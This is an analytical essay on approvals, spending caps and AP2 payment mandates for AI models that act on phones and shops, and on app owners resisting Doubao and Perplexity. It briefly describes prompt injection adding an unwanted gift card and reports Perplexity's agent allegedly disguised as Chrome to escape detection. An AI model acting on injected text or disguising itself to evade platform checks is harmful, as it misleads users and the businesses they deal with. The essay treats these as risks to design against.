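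Some users need this information in another form. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), blind participants who discussed agents for desktop computers wanted the agent to explain what it planned and to let them confirm actions that are hard to undo. For them, a preview of the photo would need a spoken description that includes what the edit changed.

One approval should also cover only one attempt. Zhang and colleagues include repetition in their classification because pressing "Save" twice does no harm, but some other actions have a new effect each time they are repeated. If the first messaging app seems to fail, the assistant should ask again before trying another, because the user approved only the first.

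### Do frequent prompts defeat the purpose?

People delegate tasks to save effort, and each prompt reduces that saving. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Apple seems aware of the problem, since it tells developers to ask clarifying questions sparingly.

An assistant that asks for approval only at consequential steps will still pause in most of the tasks that companies advertise, such as ordering food or sending photos, because these nearly always end in a side effect. Defenders of the view can point out that an assistant that stopped only for the AndroidControl tasks that annotators rated moderate or significant would have stopped in about one task in thirteen. That rate is low because the AndroidControl tasks were mostly browsing.

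Pausing once per task for approval is still worthwhile if it replaces forty taps. The trade-off is worse for scheduled tasks, each of which could prompt the user every day, sometimes while they are asleep or driving. Some assistants offer "Always allow" settings for this reason, but these remove the pause for approval.

Better timing could reduce the burden of approving steps without removing it. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a design for people who are mostly busy with something else. The user can open a view of the task at any time to check progress, change the goal or take direct control, and the agent's requests for attention appear in that same view. The user can then deal with a request when it suits them, with the context in front of them. This works for a photo or a sweater return, but less well for a taxi, where a ten-minute delay may mean that the price has changed or the car has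 gone.

Not everyone regards confirmations as a nuisance. One blind participant in *Are We There Yet?* objected to an agent "making decisions on its own". How much a prompt protects users also depends on whether they read it, which experiments can test.

### Can the last step reveal an earlier mistake?

A user can approve a final step that looks fine and still get the wrong result. Suppose the assistant picks the wrong one of eleven near-identical photos. The confirmation screen shows a brightened picture and the right recipient, but not the better photo in which everyone has their eyes open. A grocery order has the same problem on a larger scale, because the total can look right even if the assistant has swapped a brand or left out the milk without telling the user.

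Fuller summaries help users catch visible mistakes, such as a wrong quantity, but they don't help with options that the assistant rejected. In two of the hotel bookings that Zhou and colleagues observed, participants missed an error even though they could review the steps. The agent had sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it wasn't obvious whether that was wrong.

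Another reply is to add pauses earlier in the task. Zhou and colleagues worked out where to put them with the aim of saving time. A check takes time even when everything is correct, but without checks, errors build up. If each of seven steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. When the user finds a problem, they go back to the last step they approved, read forward to the first error, explain the correction, and wait while the agent redoes the work. A longer stretch between checks makes an error more likely and takes longer to search.

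Their method weights each of these times by its probability, adds them up, and works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time. In their five-step example, the first two steps each have a 70% chance of success, the third has 90%, and the last two have 85% each. All the times are equal. Once the user has approved the first step, the best schedule is to check after the second step, after the third, and at the end. The third step gets its own check even though it is the most reliable, because the method minimizes the expected time for the whole remaining task, not for each step alone.

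The researchers tested this with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. With scheduled checks, they finished 13.54% faster on average, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. Extra pauses can therefore save time overall, which partly answers the complaint about too many prompts. However, the participants were there to supervise, and the researchers had planted the errors. Someone cooking dinner while Gemini shops may find each pause more disruptive.

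The calculation also treats every mistake as work that the agent can redo. The agent can crop a picture again, but it can't take back a photo sent to the wrong person. An assistant would therefore still need a fixed pause before sending, regardless of the timing model's result.

An assistant can also pause when the user has a choice to make, rather than at set times. *Morae* (2025) is an agent that tries to do this, for example when the user might prefer one of several similar items. Siri can similarly ask which of two contacts the user means. For the photo request, the assistant would ask "Which of these?" before editing and confirm once before sending. The difficulty is recognising a real choice. *Morae*'s evaluation counts both a missed pause and a pause one step too early as mistakes. An assistant also has to detect its own uncertainty before it can ask, so it won't ask if it is confident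 about the wrong photo.

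## The view that the user should set limits in advance and let the assistant act

Approval works only if the user is available to give it. Concert tickets can sell out while someone is in a meeting, and a price that drops at three in the morning may rise again before the user wakes. Some companies and researchers therefore want users to decide beforehand what an assistant may do, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend. Ordinary software then checks each action against those conditions, and the assistant carries on without asking.

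Besides being convenient, a limit set in advance can hold even when the model is wrong or an attacker has tricked it. According to the *Security and Privacy Considerations* of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or message steers an assistant away from the user's request. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. On that premise, telling the model to stay under $60 achieves little, and something outside the model has to refuse payments above that limit.

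### Who favours limits set in advance

Payment companies are the keenest supporters of this view. A Visa vice president, quoted in an announcement by the payments firm Crossmint (2026), wants consumers to authorise payments by agents "with clear limits". *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, by the payment processor Worldline, describes a shopper who gives an agent "specific, bounded authority" to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers on release day for less than €250. Visa and Worldline both earn money from card payments, so they have an obvious interest in purchases that go through without waiting for anyone's approval.

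Among assistant makers, Google has gone furthest towards this approach, although it combines limits with confirmations. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, points businesses that deploy agents towards "deterministic" controls, which give the same answer every time.

Research on delegated authority for agents supports parts of this view. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), a paper from Ariel University in Israel, looks at how agents send each other payment details and identity documents. It proposes access tokens that expire quickly, so that a stolen or forgotten token soon stops working. It also proposes customer authentication, which requires the user to be present at some point.

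### Standing permissions and spending caps in Gemini

A standing permission is approval the user gives once for a type of action, so the assistant does not have to ask each time. Gemini has two kinds, which are easy to confuse because both use the words "Always allow".

For screen control on Android, "Always allow" lets Gemini operate other apps without asking first. It doesn't authorise payments, since Google still tells users to complete the final step themselves. In Gemini Tasks, "Always allow" applies to particular routine actions. Google's example is adding Cheerios to a grocery cart, which costs nothing until someone checks out.

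A spending cap limits how much the assistant can spend rather than which types of action it can take. Google calls its cap "hard", but then says only that Gemini "is designed to stay within your budget". The cap is hard only if the wallet or the card network blocks payments above it. Gemini makes these purchases through AP2, which suggests software outside the model does at least some of the checking.

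With pre-approval, the user agrees to a purchase before the assistant has found the exact item or price. In agentic checkout, a separate Google feature, the user only sets a target price in advance. When the price falls, Google shows a review page with the old, new and target prices, and the user still has to tap "Buy for me". Gemini Tasks can buy without that tap if the user has already agreed.

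Users in the United States can follow such purchases on a new page in Google Wallet called Agents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, the page lists each open task with its budget, expiry date, delivery address and permitted shops. Google also sets some limits that users can't lift, such as a ban on buying alcohol, tobacco or weapons.

The shop's website may limit how much Gemini can do alone. Clubic, a French technology site, points out that in Google's Instacart example, Gemini fills the cart but leaves the user to place the order.

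### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies, according to IBM. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2, released at the same time, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

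The protocol is built on mandates. A mandate is a cryptographically signed record of what a user has authorised an assistant to buy, and on what conditions. The signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the record. Older articles describe "intent mandates" and "cart mandates", but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines these two types:

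- A Checkout Mandate covers what the assistant may buy. The shop checks it.
- A Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card. The wallet that supplies the card checks it, as do the shop's payment processor and, where it takes part, the card network.

Either type of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions, such as a maximum price, while a closed one covers a single finished order with an exact total.

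The assistant drafts the mandates but can't approve them. A separate screen, which AP2 calls the trusted surface, shows the draft to the user and asks for consent, typically with a fingerprint or face scan. A language model may not run this screen, because a model that misunderstood the order could also misdescribe it to the user.

When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

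1. The assistant fills a cart, and the shop signs the resulting checkout. Under Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which connects AP2 to a wider shopping standard, this signature covers the items and the prices.
2. The assistant drafts closed mandates for that checkout. The user reads and approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them.
3. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a temporary substitute for the card details. It may involve the card network in this step.
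4. The shop checks that the approved order is the one it signed, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout, a short string of characters computed from its contents. If anyone changes an item or a price, the hash no longer matches, so an assistant can't use approval for a lasagna to buy headphones.

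When the user will be away, the assistant must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The user then approves open mandates. These include the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the assistant's secret key. Once the assistant finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates itself and submits them with the open ones.

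| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished order and the exact payment | Conditions, such as permitted products, shops and a maximum amount |
| What the assistant signs | Nothing | The finished order and payment |
| What the shop checks | The approved order matches the one it signed | The same, and that the order meets the conditions on products and shops |
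| What the wallet and card network check | The user's approval of this payment | The user's approval of the conditions, the assistant's signature, and that the payment meets the conditions |

A shop that can't tell whether an order meets the conditions can ask the user to approve it directly. Any checker that encounters a type of condition it doesn't recognise must treat that condition as failed. This rule is cautious and will sometimes block orders the user would have liked.

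Under one of AP2's two arrangements, "signed by the user" means that the company behind the assistant holds the signing key and signs after its own screen has recorded the user's consent. One company may perform every role in the protocol. The shop is then trusting that company's software, much as it trusts a payment app today. AP2 requires the company to keep the key where the assistant can't access it.

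There is little public experience with any of this. Lumar, a company that tracks standards for AI shopping, found no verified live use by third parties as of late July 2026. Google has used AP2 in Gemini since November but hasn't published how many purchases the checks have blocked.

### What Visa and Mastercard add

Visa and Mastercard issue tokens for purchases by agents, so the assistant doesn't have to handle the card number. Google says that purchases in Gemini use tokens on supported cards from both networks, and that American Express will follow.

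Crossmint sells access to Visa's programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce. It lets people with eligible US cards create a token for an agent if the bank that issued the card approves. Spending limits apply to the token, and a third company, Basis Theory, stores the real card details away from the agent. The announcement lists several assistants that can use the scheme, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. The risk of agents exposing card details seems real, because a review cited by Crossmint found insecure handling of credentials in 7.1% of published add-ons for OpenClaw.

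Mastercard has focused more on recording what users permit. With Google, it developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. Verifiable Intent is compatible with AP2 and now also belongs to the FIDO Alliance. The log doesn't block a bad purchase by itself, but a bank or shop can check the purchase against it.

Unlike Visa's programme, Mastercard's Agent Pay for AI, launched in June 2026, handles tiny payments between machines, such as an agent buying data from a website piece by piece. According to Bitcoinist's *Mastercard Just Built A Payment Network For AI Agents*, which relays a report by Fortune, the service stores users' permissions on a public blockchain so that several parties can check them without relying on a central authority.

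Tokens and mandates protect against different errors. A token with a spending limit protects the card if the assistant leaks its credentials or tries to overspend. The token contains nothing about groceries, so only a mandate that sets conditions on the order itself can catch the wrong lasagna.

### A grocery order with a $60 cap

Suppose a user asks for the groceries in Google's announcement: a lasagna, strawberries, cucumbers, vanilla ice cream and a box of Cheerios. The user sets a cap of $60, pre-approves the order and leaves for work. The food costs $32, including $12 for the lasagna and $5 for the strawberries, and delivery costs $10, so the total should be $42.

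The cap stops large errors. If the assistant orders six lasagnas, the total rises to $102 and the wallet blocks the payment. If hidden text on a product page causes the assistant to add a $50 gift card, the total is $92 and the payment is also blocked. The cap can also stop a correct order. When delivery costs $30, the same groceries come to $62, which is over the cap.

But the cap is $18 above the expected total, so it won't stop an error that adds $18 or less, or one that makes the order cheaper.

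| What goes wrong | Total | Condition that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item: dried lasagna sheets for $3 instead of a ready-made lasagna | $33 | A list of exact products and quantities |
| Unwanted substitute: pecan ice cream at the same price as vanilla | $42 | A list of acceptable alternatives for each item |
| Repeated small orders: the assistant places the order three times | $42 each, $126 in all | A limit on the number of orders and a total budget |
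| Poor price: strawberries for $14 instead of $5 | $51 | A price limit for each item, or a lower cap |

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* supports the product list. The user can name several acceptable products for each item, and the shop must reject an order that contains anything else or the wrong quantity. This works well for substitutes the assistant chooses, but grocery shops often make substitutions later, when staff packing the order find a product out of stock. By then the shop has already checked the mandate, so the user would also need to tell the shop not to substitute.

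For repeated orders, AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit each payment with an amount range and the total with a budget. For a weekly shop, the user could allow one order a week, at most four orders, and $200 in all. Without permission to repeat, the assistant may present the mandate again only after it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed.

Enforcing a budget requires a running total, though, and not every checker keeps one. FARIGATE, a tool for checking agents' payments, records AP2's budget and repetition limits but doesn't enforce them yet. The payments company Dakota warns customers about a related problem in its own system, where each payee has a separate budget unless the customer sets an overall limit. Without one, a $60 limit would allow $180 in spending across three approved shops.

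A poor price is the hardest of the four to catch. AP2 has no standard condition for the price of a single item. Lowering the cap to $45 would block the $51 order, but it would also block a correct order whenever delivery cost $4 more than usual. Developers may define new types of condition, but a shop that hasn't adopted them would have to refuse the order. *Agentic checkout*, one developer's project for a different shopping protocol, shows that item-level checks are feasible. Its wallet fetches the cart directly from the shop instead of relying on the agent's version, then checks the category and price of each item.

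AP2's designers accept that an assistant may choose badly and aim to limit the worst case. In their example, the user allows up to $200 for a pair of gold trainers, and the assistant buys them for $199. The purchase passes every check, even if another shop had them for $120.

AP2's standard conditions also don't cover the delivery address, so a correct $42 order could go to the user's old flat. The spending cap could be misread too. AP2 specifies the amount range in cents, so $60 is written as "6000", but one of its examples gives a maximum of "100.50", apparently in dollars. A wallet that assumed dollars would treat the $60 cap as $6,000. Version 0.2 is a pre-release, and this inconsistency should be easy to fix.

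### Objections to limits set in advance

Users can't foresee every case. Someone who sets a $60 cap is thinking about overspending and probably not about pecans. AP2 calls the user back when the preset conditions don't settle the matter, so this view still needs approval as a fallback. If the user is in a meeting and misses the request, the groceries don't get ordered.

Narrow conditions catch more errors, but they also cause more of these interruptions and take longer to read. A weekly shop of forty items, with two acceptable products for each, would put eighty product names on the trusted surface, and few people would read them all before pressing their thumb to the phone. Limits suit groceries less well than purchases that a person can describe exactly, such as Worldline's trainers or two tickets to a particular concert.

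Limits are also harder to write for actions that don't involve money. AP2's designers think its model could extend beyond payments, but they have only defined conditions for purchases. A user who asks the assistant to brighten a photo and send it to Mum could in principle allow only one message, to one number, within the next ten minutes. That would prevent a duplicate or a wrong recipient, but not a poor choice of photo.

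Standing permissions also accumulate. A user might allow Gemini to operate apps in March, let it fill grocery carts in June, and approve a weekly order in September. Each permission made sense at the time, but by December the user may have forgotten all three.

The simplest remedy is to make permissions expire. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task requires, and its example mandate for buying trainers is valid for one hour. But the expiry date is optional, and a weekly order needs a mandate that lasts for weeks. When a mandate has to last, limiting it to one product from one shop reduces the damage it can do if the user forgets about it.

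Revocation, or withdrawing a permission before it expires, is less developed. AP2 recommends that assistants let users manage their active mandates and notify them about purchases. Google's Agents page partly does this, but to cancel a task users have to go to Gemini or, more crudely, remove the payment card. Android users have to open the page in a browser because the Android Wallet app doesn't include it. The page covers only purchases, so users who want to review everything Gemini is allowed to do also have to check the separate settings for screen control and connected apps.

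It is also unclear how a cancellation would reach every shop and wallet that might still accept the mandate. AP2 defines four error messages for refused mandates, but none is specifically for mandates the user has withdrawn. *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticises AP2 for having no way to shut off a compromised agent while it is running. BIAN is promoting a rival protocol, and some of its criticism may be out of date because it uses the terms of AP2's first version. Even if cancellation works, users can only revoke permissions they remember, and they may not notice a problem until the first bad purchase arrives.

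The most serious objection is that a signed mandate shows what the user authorised but not whether the assistant understood the request. If the assistant mistakes "lasagna" for dried sheets and writes the sheets into the mandate, every later check will confirm that it bought the right thing. When the assistant repeats the request back, the user can catch the mistake only if the wording reveals it. "Lasagna, 1" would look right to a user who wanted a ready-made meal, even if the assistant had picked the sheets.

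BIAN adds that AP2 doesn't record why the assistant chose a particular cart, and concludes that there is no evidence for resolving disputes. That conclusion is too strong for the current version, whose mandates and receipts show what each party approved, though not why the assistant chose those products. The signature may count against a user who disputes the charge, because it shows that they approved the sheets. Expiry, narrow scope and revocation can limit the harm from a misunderstanding, but they don't make one less likely.

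## The dispute over whether apps must also give permission

Approval steps and spending limits involve only the user and the assistant, but many app owners think they should have a say too. When ByteDance released a phone whose assistant could operate other companies' apps, the owners of several of China's largest apps refused to let it work with them, even though users had authorised it. In the United States, Amazon has been in court since November 2025 with Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent that signs in to customers' accounts at their request.

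### The user's permission, or the app's as well

One position is that the user's permission is enough. Anyone allowed to tap "Send" in a messaging app may have an assistant tap it. People already hand their phone to a friend while driving, and people who can't press a screen use voice-control software. As Sacks sets out the argument, the data belongs to the phone's owner, who has already told the agent what to do with it, so perhaps nobody else needs to agree.

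The opposing position is that both the user and the app's owner must give permission, which is often called dual authorisation. The owner has to keep accounts secure and may be held responsible for the assistant's mistakes. The app also holds messages and photos from people who never chose the assistant. On this view, permission to use an app doesn't include permission to bring in software that copies whatever appears on its screen.

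Whether an app's permission should be required depends largely on who could be harmed. Users can accept a risk to their own money or privacy, so an app that refuses an assistant for the user's own good is overruling the user. But users can't accept a risk on behalf of others, such as the other people in a chat or a bank that may have to refund a payment. If the only loss is the app's advertising income, the owner has a reason to object, but the objection doesn't protect users or third parties.

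Declared actions mostly avoid this dispute, because a developer who describes an action to the system has already agreed to its use. Screen control works without the developer's agreement, and the Doubao phone used it for almost everything.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance and ZTE launched the Nubia M153 phone on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495) and offered it only to developers and people in the industry. It sold out immediately, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). In the official demonstration video, the Doubao assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. Most of the apps it operated, including Taobao and JD.com, belonged to other companies.

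Apps began blocking the assistant within two days. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, by Lv, Li and Zheng, reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged users out when the assistant tried to run it, with a message about an abnormality in the "login environment". The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank warned users to switch the assistant off before continuing. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked it too. Early users also reported locked accounts and interrupted payments, according to Digital Watch's *Growing app restrictions hit ByteDance’s AI smartphone rollout*.

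Tencent's messaging team denied targeting the phone, saying it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security controls. The Doubao team told critics on the social network Weibo that there was no hacking involved, that users had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, and that the assistant left payments and identity checks to them.

ByteDance then backed down in stages. It first stopped Doubao from operating WeChat, and later switched off its access to financial services, rewards features and competitive games. Caixin Global says the company cited security and fairness. Fairness presumably refers to the games and rewards, since an assistant could collect daily bonuses or play for hours on the user's behalf. ByteDance also approached other phone makers, but most declined to give Doubao such deep access to their systems.

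A consumer version followed on 14 September 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the feature that had caused the dispute, which operates the phone through simulated taps, was now only in beta. Two days later, Nubia launched the NaviX Ultra, a new phone with the assistant.

On the evening of 24 September, owners of the new phone reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had shown a warning about their device and forced them out. The Doubao team said its assistant had done nothing in Tencent's game systems. Nobody has confirmed the cause. If the team is right, the game may have been reacting to the phone itself. Users could then lose access to an app just because their phone has a particular assistant on it.

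By then ByteDance had started asking developers what they would allow. Its Screen Automation Execution Protocol lets them decide by app, by page and by intended action, and they can refuse by form or email. After a 30-day consultation, ByteDance published a list of 151 apps whose developers had refused, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay, as Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* reported on 15 October. ByteDance updates the list every Wednesday.

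ByteDance says it will not operate apps whose developers have explicitly declined and will gradually extend the feature to others. Developers can therefore refuse under the protocol, but silence seems to count as agreement. Doubao could operate a small developer's app even if that developer has never heard of the protocol.

The refusals leave users to finish some tasks themselves. If someone with a NaviX Ultra asks Doubao to brighten a photo and send it to Mum on WeChat, they will have to send it themselves. In theory, Tencent could let the assistant open the sharing page but not the user's chats. Tencent's entry on the list suggests that it has rejected that kind of compromise, at least for now.

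### Security, liability or revenue

People have offered three explanations for the refusals, and each has some evidence behind it.

*Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, says that WeChat's fraud controls track how people swipe, scroll, pause and pay, and treat unusual patterns as suspicious. Under the security explanation, an assistant that taps at exact points without hesitating would look much like a stolen account under remote control. This makes Tencent's denial fairly believable, because fraud detection could have logged people out without anyone deciding to block Doubao. However, developers have to choose to go on ByteDance's list, so the denial can't explain Tencent's position in October.

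ByteDance's promise to leave payments to the user addresses only part of the security concern, because Doubao can still read screens where it takes no action. Sacks cites an industry expert in the Southern Metropolis Daily who said that the assistant uploads images of the screen to ByteDance's servers at each step of a task that involves planning. The expert added that ByteDance doesn't store the images or train its models on them. Even so, the assistant could upload an image showing a bank balance during a task unrelated to money.

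The liability explanation is based more on reasoning than on reported cases. Computer science professor Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, quoted by his university, Singapore Management University, raised concerns about errors and about who is accountable when an agent acts without the user's explicit approval. A bank that can't tell the assistant's taps from the customer's has good reason to worry about this, however the rules end up assigning responsibility for mistaken transfers.

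More evidence supports the revenue explanation. Varakantham warned that agents will reduce the time people spend in apps, and therefore advertising income. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, said that internet companies see data as their lifeline and don't want outside software to have high-level permissions. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

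Tencent has been in similar disputes before. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on people's WeChat conversations. In 2020 it blocked links from two workplace apps, Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, citing privacy. Tencent's concerns may have been valid in both cases, but its actions also protected WeChat from competitors.

The list of refusals also suggests that competition plays a part. Of the 151 apps, 65 belong to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the short-video company Kuaishou and 11 to the delivery company Meituan. These four companies, which each compete with ByteDance in at least one business, account for 113 apps, or three quarters of the list. The list also includes the rival AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi. Several other apps are easier to explain by security, such as those of two large banks and of Ezviz, which makes home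 security products.

The totals don't prove a commercial motive, because the list gives no reasons and large companies have more apps. A careful developer might refuse all access to avoid relying on ByteDance to respect limits on individual pages. But security alone doesn't easily explain why a company would refuse access to 65 apps when it could have protected the sensitive pages and allowed the rest.

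Alipay refuses Doubao, but Sacks describes a portal that Alipay built, called Zhixiabao, through which AI agents can order food or use financial services. Alipay evidently accepts agents but wants them to come through a portal it controls, where it can check what they do and keep the customer.

Varakantham thinks the two sides could coexist if agents paid for access to apps or shared revenue with them. That would address the dispute over money but would not protect the privacy of other people in a chat. It might even reduce their privacy, because apps would then be selling access to messages those people wrote.

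### How far Chinese rules require both permissions

On the day the Doubao phone went on sale, a Chinese standards body called the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee published guidelines on how agents should interact with other software. Under these guidelines, an agent must not imitate the user to get around an app's verification measures.

This rule is narrower than dual authorisation. An agent could follow it by stopping at every password and face scan, and still read and tap through the rest of an app whose developer had never agreed. Doubao's team would probably say that its assistant already works this way. Lv and colleagues reported that a dual authorisation mechanism would still take time to set up.

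The guidelines also seem to have little legal force. They come from a standards committee, and Lv and colleagues mention no penalty for breaking them. In March 2026, Sacks wrote that no rule stopped other phone makers from giving an AI agent the same system permission that Doubao has. Her industry contacts in Beijing told her that regulators were watching how the phone was used before deciding whether to intervene. ByteDance's later promise to respect refusals therefore looks more like company policy than compliance with a law.

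Several proposals would go further. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University suggests standards, possibly mandatory, under which Doubao would detect a risky action, pause and return control to the user. This resembles Google's takeovers and still wouldn't need the app's agreement. A financial technology industry alliance has published recommendations for agents that handle money.

Others want to regulate the assistant as a competitor. ByteDance, which makes Doubao, also owns the video app Douyin, which has its own shopping service. ByteDance therefore has a commercial interest in this dispute, as the apps' owners do, and Doubao could favour Douyin when a user asks for the cheapest kettle. Under one proposal, competition law would forbid Doubao from steering people there.

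### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

An American court has considered a similar question in a case about a browser rather than a phone assistant. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can sign in to a person's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, and sued in November 2025.

Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and creating security risks. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says the two companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, but Perplexity started again and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. A disguise like this would prevent any shop from identifying an agent and refusing it access.

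Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep its browser out. It argued that Amazon really objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". This is the revenue explanation again, and Perplexity gains if a court believes it.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that it broke a computer fraud law. On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. The main law in the case, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It also requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

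The appeals court found that Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's agent needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the court viewed the users as accessing the site, with Perplexity's software as their tool. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The ruling comes close to the position that an assistant may tap any button its user is allowed to tap.

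Judge Milan Smith added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

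The judges decided only whether to ban the agent while the lawsuit continues, and Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court. They considered whether Perplexity had probably broken a hacking law. They did not order Amazon to make its shop work for agents, so Amazon may still be able to block them by technical means.

It is also uncertain how this reasoning would apply to a phone. If a shopper who directs Comet is the one accessing Amazon, then a phone owner who directs an assistant is arguably the one accessing an app. But Comet is a browser that people install to visit websites, while Doubao is built into the phone's operating system and can read the screen of every app. That difference might matter to a court, particularly if the assistant had read something its user hadn't asked it to read.

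### Signal's objection on behalf of message partners

Signal, a non-profit messaging service that carries no advertising, may have the strongest argument for giving apps a say, because its argument doesn't depend on lost income. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, has warned that agents threaten "to break the blood-brain barrier between the application layer and the OS layer". That is, an assistant with access to the whole system connects apps that the phone was keeping apart.

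Whether apps must also give permission affects both people in a private chat. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. But the recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an assistant with screen access can then read it too. If the assistant's model runs in a data centre, the text may leave the phone. The recipient has agreed to the assistant, but the sender hasn't, may not know it is there, and can't switch it off from their own phone.

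People have always been able to share the private messages they receive. Mum can show one to her neighbour or photograph the screen, but she chooses which message to share. An assistant looking for a dinner address may go through a whole list of chats, and Mum may not realise that it has.

Asking the user for consent more often wouldn't solve this, because the user is the wrong person to ask. It might not even protect the user. Wang Yuan, a Chinese scholar of data law, favours consent that adjusts as an agent's use of data changes, but warns that pop-ups stop working when there are too many. Asking every sender isn't practical either, because an assistant would need forty answers before it could read a group chat with forty members.

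The practical remedy is an opt-out for developers, so that a messaging app can keep agents out for everyone who uses it. Signal has built a partial one by blocking screenshots by default, first in its Windows 11 app in May 2025, in response to Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves images of the screen. But a recipient may be able to turn the block off and expose the sender again, and the block may not stop an assistant that reads an app's text through Android's accessibility service. A more reliable opt-out would have to come from the company that makes the operating system.

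Signal's argument applies less to declared actions. If the user tells an assistant to send one photo and the messaging app accepts it without revealing any chats, nobody the user chats with loses privacy. The argument therefore supports letting apps block assistants from reading other people's messages more strongly than it supports letting apps refuse assistants altogether.

### European rules for rival assistants on Android

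The main objection to app vetoes is that they let dominant platforms decide which assistant a person may use. A shopper who dislikes a small shop's policy can go elsewhere, but WeChat is much harder to avoid in China, where people use it for messages, payments and bookings. An assistant that can't operate it is far less useful there. Alibaba and Tencent also make their own AI apps, Qwen and Yuanbao, so they can block a competitor's assistant and promote theirs.

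Google has similar power on Android because it makes the operating system. Gemini can operate other apps in the background, but assistants that users install, such as ChatGPT, currently can't do this in the same way. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission issued a binding order under the Digital Markets Act requiring Google to change this. The courts can still review the order, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (European Commission, 2026).

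The order covers 11 features, and Google must open nearly all of them in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. It can't charge for access or require users to make a rival their default assistant first. Google also will no longer decide whether certified assistants can use several of its own apps. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), a certified assistant will be able to draft Gmail messages, manage Calendar events, read and write texts in Google's Messages app, and place calls.

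The order's position on whether other companies' apps must give permission depends on the method the assistant uses. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes declared actions as tasks that "the apps and the user" have both chosen to make available, which amounts to dual authorisation, though it doesn't use that term. For screen control, it mentions only the user's consent.

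Apps get some protection from screen control, because they will be able to hide sensitive views from the assistant operating them. Google may also let developers block automation in parts of their apps, or keep an app's content away from assistants that make unprompted suggestions, but the order doesn't require it to do either. It is therefore partly up to Google whether Signal gets the kind of opt-out it would need.

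The order relies on certification rather than a general veto for apps. An assistant will need certification to use five of the features, including declared actions and screen control. Google or an independent certifier may test whether the assistant checks with the user again before sensitive or irreversible actions, avoids accidental disclosure and resists attacks. Gemini has to meet the same conditions. Users can waive the certification requirement for a particular assistant on a particular device.

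Google's security staff object strongly to that waiver. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, call such loopholes "a gift to scammers", who could talk a frightened person into approving a malicious assistant. They also object that any app can ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification. This access requires the user's consent, but not that of the people whose messages appear on the screen.

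Twelve security professionals signed their post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they may gain from stricter checks. But the scenario is realistic, because scammers already persuade people to hand over access to their phones, and a caller could easily talk someone through changing one more setting.

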